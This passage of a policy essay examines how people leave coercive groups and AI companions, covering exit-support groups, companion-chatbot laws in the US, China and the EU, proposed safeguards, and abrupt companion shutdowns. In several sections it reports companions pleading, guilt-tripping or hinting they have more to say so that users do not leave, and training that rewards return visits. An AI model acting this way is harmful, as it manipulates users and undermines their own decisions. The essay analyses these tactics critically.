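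The Swedish former members also valued meeting people who had left similar groups. They had struggled to explain their past to anyone else, and one used to say she had been at boarding school. Another considered the former-member communities she found on Facebook and YouTube at least as important as the trauma therapy she said had saved her life. But people who answer a Facebook advert are probably more likely than others to enjoy such communities. A network of former members can also become the only place where someone feels understood, and may encourage her to see everything in her past as abuse.

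Some organisations offer more practical help. Footsteps, in New York, offers people who leave ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities scholarships, career advice and help with family court cases, as well as peer groups. Someone who left school with little English or maths may need this kind of help more than an argument about doctrine. It is much like the advocacy that worked in Michigan, but no one seems to have tested it in a similar trial. A trial would be feasible because these organisations often have more applicants than scholarships and could award some scholarships by lottery.

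Governments have begun to apply the idea of coercive control to groups. France made it a crime in 2001 to exploit someone in a state of "psychological subjection", and in 2024 to put someone in that state. In 2025 the state parliament of Victoria, Australia, began an inquiry into how cults and "organised fringe groups" recruit and control people, after former members of a church in Geelong spoke publicly about their experiences. The inquiry focused on coercive methods rather than beliefs.

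That focus avoids making judges decide which religions are true, but abusive control is hard to define. A monastery controls its members' time, money and outside contact, and many monks would say that this is why they joined. A member may also insist in court that she is free, which is the same problem that defeated the deprogrammers. Courts could enforce a law that requires groups to let people leave with their savings and documents without deciding whether she is right.

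## Exit safeguards for AI companions

Users can leave an AI companion without first finding housing or recovering their savings, as some people leaving a partner or group must. They mostly need an app that doesn't obstruct their leaving or contact them afterward, and it helps to have someone else to talk to. Companies could do much of this cheaply, but few laws require it. Most companion laws so far focus on other measures, such as reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

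### The law in December 2026

California's governor signed SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the law, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", "at least every three hours" in a continuing conversation. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person might think it is human.

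An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also covers adults. Its section on reminders, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires the operator to tell the user at the start of an interaction that she "is not communicating with a human". This opening notice is required at most once a day, but the operator must repeat it "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions". Users can sue under California's law, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California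 Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Neither law limits what a companion may say when an adult tries to leave.

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, they restrict some manipulative tactics, such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts abandoned, but only for minors. A New York State Senate bill from January 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would similarly ban chatbot features "considered unsafe for minors".

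China has the broadest rules. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must offer "convenient ways for users to exit the service". When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and "must not obstruct exit through continued interaction". Providers may not aim to replace social contact or induce addiction, and they may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

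Latham & Watkins lists a reminder of time spent, given every two hours, as one of the duties towards users who seem dependent. The full text of the measures, which the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies the reminder to everyone who uses a companion continuously for two hours.

These duties are hard to enforce. Article 8 bans catering to users so excessively that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships, but a regulator would struggle to show that an app had damaged a user's relationships. According to Just Security, the safety assessment that providers must file has no category for emotional dependence. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can also order a service to close.

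The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Its AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a sad goodbye that delays a user by a minute probably wouldn't break that ban. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative and addictive design. In a non-binding resolution that November, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

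Under the rule S + C > A, a person stays while satisfaction (S) and exit costs (C) together exceed the alternatives (A). Companies or legislators could choose from safeguards that act on different parts of this rule.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to change | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbyes | Pressure at the moment of leaving | A research companion, over a few minutes |
| Easy deletion | Lowers C | Only proposed |
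| Fewer notifications | Prompts to come back | Phone notifications in general |
| Portable history | Lowers the cost of switching | Only proposed, though some Chinese users could export chats |
| Reminders | Lowers S, if the user overrates the companion | Messages to gamblers |
| Prompts towards people | Raises A | Only proposed as a way to help people leave |
| Self-set limits and lockouts | Keeps a decision in force during bad hours | Phone limits and gambling bans |
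| Training without a reward for return visits | Stops retention tactics from developing | Only proposed |

### Goodbyes and deletion

A company can instruct its companion to say goodbye when the user does, and have a second model check each farewell and replace any that pleads or teases. Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating app Bumble similarly detects nude photos and blurs them before the recipient sees them. The farewell experiments give this safeguard the most direct evidence of any in the table, but it may save a user only a minute or two.

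A ban on guilt would also miss the tactic that delayed people most, which was hinting that the companion had one more thing to say. China's wording covers this tactic because it prohibits continuing the interaction, whatever emotion the companion appeals to. But a strict version of that rule could be dangerous when someone says goodbye because she is about to kill herself. The Chinese rules separately require providers to intervene in that case, so a companion has to distinguish such a goodbye from an ordinary one, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

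Deleting an account lets a user leave for good, but the company may first appeal to them to stay. In 2025 Character.AI warned users deleting their accounts that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". One Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' analysis called this "weirdly manipulative" and thought it would make children reconsider at the last moment. The company has to warn people that deletion is permanent, but it could do so with a plain list of what it will delete.

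Another problem with easy deletion is that some people want to keep the record of a relationship that mattered to them. If deleting the account means destroying two years of conversations, they may keep the account and start using it again. A company could instead offer to lock the history for, say, six months and refuse to unlock it early. Users would lose nothing permanently, but they couldn't resume the conversation on a bad night.

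### Notifications and portable history

The simplest limit on notifications is to stop a companion from ever writing first. A milder limit lets the user choose when it can write. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) tested limits on ordinary phone notifications. People who received theirs in three batches a day were in a better mood and felt more in control than people who received them as usual, while those who received none became more anxious. Batching may suit messages from colleagues better than messages from a companion, because a user who knows her companion will write at eight may arrange her evening around it.

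Letting users take their chat history with them is supposed to reduce what they lose by leaving. China's rules require providers to let people copy their chats, but a character rebuilt from those chats on another service may not feel the same. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site on what happens when a companion company shuts down, explains that a character's personality also depends on its written description, the underlying model, the system that selects memories, and the safety rules.

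Even perfect portability would mainly help people switch companions. It makes rival apps better alternatives, which helps someone whose provider has raised its prices but not someone who wants to spend less time with any companion. An archive of old chats may even make it harder for some people to quit. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of research at the MIT Media Lab, reports that users who think a loss is reversible can get stuck trying to restore the old personality from saved chats.

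### Reminders that the companion isn't human

The accounts that Shen and colleagues collected suggest that many people who stay too long with an AI companion remember that it is an AI, though legislators seem to assume that they stay partly because they forget. One person wrote that the hardest part was knowing it wasn't real and being too used to it to stop. Another preferred the AI because it couldn't be hurt or disappointed. Reminding the first person that the companion is an AI would repeat something she already cries about, and the same reminder would give the second another reason to confide.

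Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that such reminders could do harm, because someone who is isolated and upset may feel worse when told mid-conversation that nobody is there. They call for research on when and how to remind people. New York already requires the reminders, but neither the case for them nor the argument against them is based on a trial.

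People who have come to believe that their chatbot is conscious might benefit most. New York's notice doesn't contradict this belief, because a user can accept that she isn't communicating with a human and still think the chatbot is conscious.

The timing of reminders is also a problem. Character.AI's American users spend an average of 75 to 80 minutes a day on the app, according to *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The average user would never see a reminder that appears after two or three hours of continuous use. Someone who talks to her companion for 50 minutes six times a day might not see one either, if the timer restarts each time.

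Reminders about time have been better tested in gambling. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied an online slot machine that began showing players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. About nine times as many sessions ended at that point as before the message was introduced, but that was still only around 1% of the sessions that reached 1,000 games. Companies that make AI companions could run a much better study, since they have to send these reminders anyway and could randomly vary the wording.

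### Prompts towards other people

A companion can ask whether the user has told her sister about a bad week at work, or suggest that she ring a friend before they carry on talking. This is the only safeguard on the list that tries to improve her alternatives to the companion. It could easily fail, because she may take this as rejection, learn to swipe past it, or have nobody to ring.

Helping someone find company also does much more for her than telling her to find it. The advocates who helped women after a shelter stay went with them to look for housing and jobs instead of just giving them phone numbers. In the companion trial, the first-term students who became less lonely were those the researchers had paired with a classmate. An AI companion could come closer to this kind of help by telling a user about a choir that meets near her on Tuesdays and asking on Wednesday how it went. A company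 could test this by adding the feature for a random half of its users and asking all of them, some months later, whom they had seen that week.

### Limits people set for themselves

A user who decides in the afternoon to stop may change her mind at two in the morning. If the chance that she gives in on any one night is q, and the nights are independent, her chance of staying away for n nights is

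(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 2%, she has a 16% chance of getting through 90 nights. If a lockout reduces q to 1%, her chance rises to 40%. So even a modest obstacle can help a lot, because it lowers q every night.

The best evidence comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants got an app that let them set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody paid them to set any. Participants who were paid to cut down for about three weeks still used their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that habit is part of what brings people back. From these two results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social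 media use.

It is a good experiment, and its main lesson probably applies to AI companions, since many people who use an app more than they want to will limit it if they can. But people don't usually feel that they are abandoning YouTube when they limit it, whereas someone who believes her companion will be lonely may never set the limit, or may lift it out of kindness.

Gamblers can use a stronger commitment device. In Great Britain, a gambler can register with GAMSTOP, which bars her from every licensed online gambling company for six months, a year or five years, and she can't cancel early. But people can get around such bans. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2000) asked people at a Quebec casino about earlier times they had barred themselves. About 30% had stopped gambling altogether during the ban, but 36% had gone back to the casino, and around half had gambled elsewhere. People who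 ask for a ban are likely to be unusually determined to stop, so their success doesn't show how much the ban itself helped.

A ban covering all companions would be harder to run. Companies would have to check every user's identity against a shared register, so even people who only want to chat about a novel would have to prove who they are. Many companions are also part of general-purpose assistants. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) looks at people who conduct relationships with a chatbot that others use for spreadsheets. Barring such a user from ChatGPT might take away a tool she needs for her job. The company could lock only the character and its history, but she could recreate something like it in a few minutes by describing the character to the assistant in a new conversation.

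A lockout also has to leave users a way to get help when they most need it. At a minimum, the locked screen could show a crisis line and the number of a friend the user chose in advance.

### What users say helped them quit

In 79 of the 334 Reddit entries that Shen and colleagues analysed, the writer rated something they had tried to help them stop or cut down their chatbot use. The most common approach, in 28 entries, was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or the account. This helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't stop.

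Replacing the chatbot with something similar seemed to work much better for people who were absorbed in role play. They wrote the stories themselves, joined role-playing groups with other people, drew, played games or took up a hobby. People described such substitutes as helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. One writer recommended hobbies that match the characters, such as trying recipes if the characters are chefs.

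Spending time with people was rated helpful in all four cases where the user had been attached to the chatbot as a companion, and unhelpful in all three where the attraction was role play. If the two groups didn't really differ, a split that clean would come up about once in 35 tries. But the researchers compared several strategies, and seven Reddit entries are too few to settle the question. The result does make sense, because time with friends can replace the affection a companion user misses but not the role play.

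These people also described their attempts on Reddit, and nobody checked on them later, so someone may have posted in the first week of a new hobby and given it up a week later. Still, most of the successful attempts involved having something else to do, as we would expect from the rule if A matters. A deletion button therefore seems rather weak by itself.

Some people cut down instead of quitting. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion called Lucian. With the help of a human therapist, she is trying to reduce her time with him from 15 hours a day to eight. That is still as long as a working day, but it would free seven hours without her having to give up Lucian.

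### Training without a reward for return visits

All these safeguards are meant to correct a companion's behavior after training has shaped it. A developer could also change the training itself, by no longer rewarding the model when users come back. Training would then reinforce pleading and flattery only if they increased the reward in some other way.

AI companions might well learn to discourage people from leaving even if return visits are removed from the training reward. Thumbs up and heart emojis also favour replies that please people, and a model can learn how to beg from novels in its training data. The change also doesn't help much if managers use retention to choose which version to release, so a restriction on rewarding return visits would have to cover release decisions too. China's ban on making dependence a goal comes closest to this, but a company can truthfully say that its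 goal is daily active users.

A more promising approach is to measure something that isolation can't improve. The developer could survey a random sample of users three months later, including those who had left, and ask whether they were glad of the time they spent and how often they saw their friends. The survey would be slow and expensive, and many of those who left wouldn't answer. A user whose companion had changed what she wanted might also say she was delighted. But the survey would include people who left, whom ordinary engagement measures count as losses even if they are doing well.

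### Companions that changed or closed overnight

Since 2023, companies have several times changed or withdrawn AI companions that many people were using. These cases are the closest we have to a test of abrupt removal.

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers in other countries also lost the feature without warning, and some took the loss as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less warm. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how De Freitas and his colleagues classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities for the two products, comparing the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after.

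Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures are counts of words in posts, so they can't show how many people became ill, and angry users may post far more than contented ones. Replika sells intimacy and ChatGPT mostly doesn't, which could explain the difference even if OpenAI's advance notice didn't help users.

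Both companies then partly reversed their decisions. Replika restored the old behaviour in March 2023 for people who had joined before the change. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option until it retired the model in February 2026. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study by Huiqian Lai of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Users wrote about the model much as people write about a dead friend. But they were also petitioning to keep it, and petitioning had worked once, so it is hard to separate grief from bargaining in their posts. That earlier success may also have kept some of them waiting for another reprieve.

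China's closures were larger. On 3 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down user-created characters on Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, which had about 166 million. They did so on 15 July, the day the new rules took effect. The rules didn't require the shutdowns. According to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026), regulators hadn't yet published detailed standards, and developers were unsure how to comply. That made removing the characters the safest course for the companies.

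*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao's users could view and export their data until ByteDance deleted it on 15 October. ByteDance pointed them to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, but users couldn't transfer their characters' memories of past conversations there. 虎嗅网 describes users trying to back up tens of thousands of messages by hand. One student, about to start the final year of school, had talked to a character for more than 200 days. After being bullied, the student had found comfort in it that was missing elsewhere.

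Other people had modelled their characters on dead relatives or partners, so they lost them a second time. Some users were still telling reporters of an "emotional void" in September, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that some suspected the government had acted because of the low birth rate. Some parents were relieved.

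Under the rule, closing a companion app takes away the user's satisfaction but doesn't improve her alternatives. She is as short of friends as before, and many smaller companion apps in China kept running, so the obvious next step is to download one. Similarly, many people whom deprogrammers seized went back to their groups once they were free. Nobody seems to have counted how many of Doubao's users moved to another companion, or asked how they were six months later.

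People also grieve for partners they were right to leave, so users' grief doesn't prove that the closures did lasting harm. Regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but they had agreed to stop, and few of them used it for company. Still, the closures show that a company can cause a good deal of distress by ending a service suddenly, and that it could avoid some of it. China's rules require notice when a service closes but set no minimum, and Doubao's users got 12 days. A company could give three months' notice, shorten the sessions gradually, and say from the beginning that the decision was final.

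### The case against restriction

Many people like their companions and are no worse off for having them. One of the self-described addicts in the Reddit study credited a "comfort bot" with helping them work through trauma and seek medical help. Nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to a study that Just Security cites, and 91.7% of them found it helpful. People can find advice helpful without getting better, but a legislator who wants to take it away ought to know that some of them would get no advice at all without it.

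De Freitas, whose research documents both the manipulative farewells and the grief, told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. Most users don't seem to need help stopping, so a rule written for the few who can't stop will mostly inconvenience the others. According to the article on Huxiu, at most about 30% of the people who use Chinese companion apps for role play or comfort return the next day.

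Adults also have a right to spend their evenings in ways that others find sad. We let people join monasteries and stay married to people their friends dislike. If a man of 70 would rather talk to an AI companion than go to a lunch club, the state would need a better reason to overrule him than its own view of what counts as company. When Doubao and Qwen closed their characters, some users asked why the companies couldn't verify ages or charge for access instead of removing the characters for everyone. Age checks could have protected children, but China's rules are also meant to prevent dependence in adults.

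An AI companion sometimes creates the preference it then satisfies, but a marriage or a religion can do the same. Deprogrammers used this reasoning to justify locking people in motel rooms. It justifies making sure that users can leave easily, but not deciding for them that they should.

This objection is therefore a strong one against closures and bans for adults, but it barely applies to most of the safeguards in the table. A neutral goodbye, a working delete button and a lockout that the user sets herself all give her more control than she had before. Compulsory reminders fall in between, because they interrupt every user to reach a few and may upset some of those few.

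Detecting dependence creates risks for the users it is meant to protect. China's rules require providers to warn users who show signs of dependence. To do that, a company has to search intimate conversations for evidence that somebody is lonely, obsessed or unable to stop, which leaves it with a list of its most attached customers. A conscientious company would use the list to send warnings, but a less scrupulous one could use it to charge those customers more. A company's records can also end up with a new owner, as Character.AI's users found.
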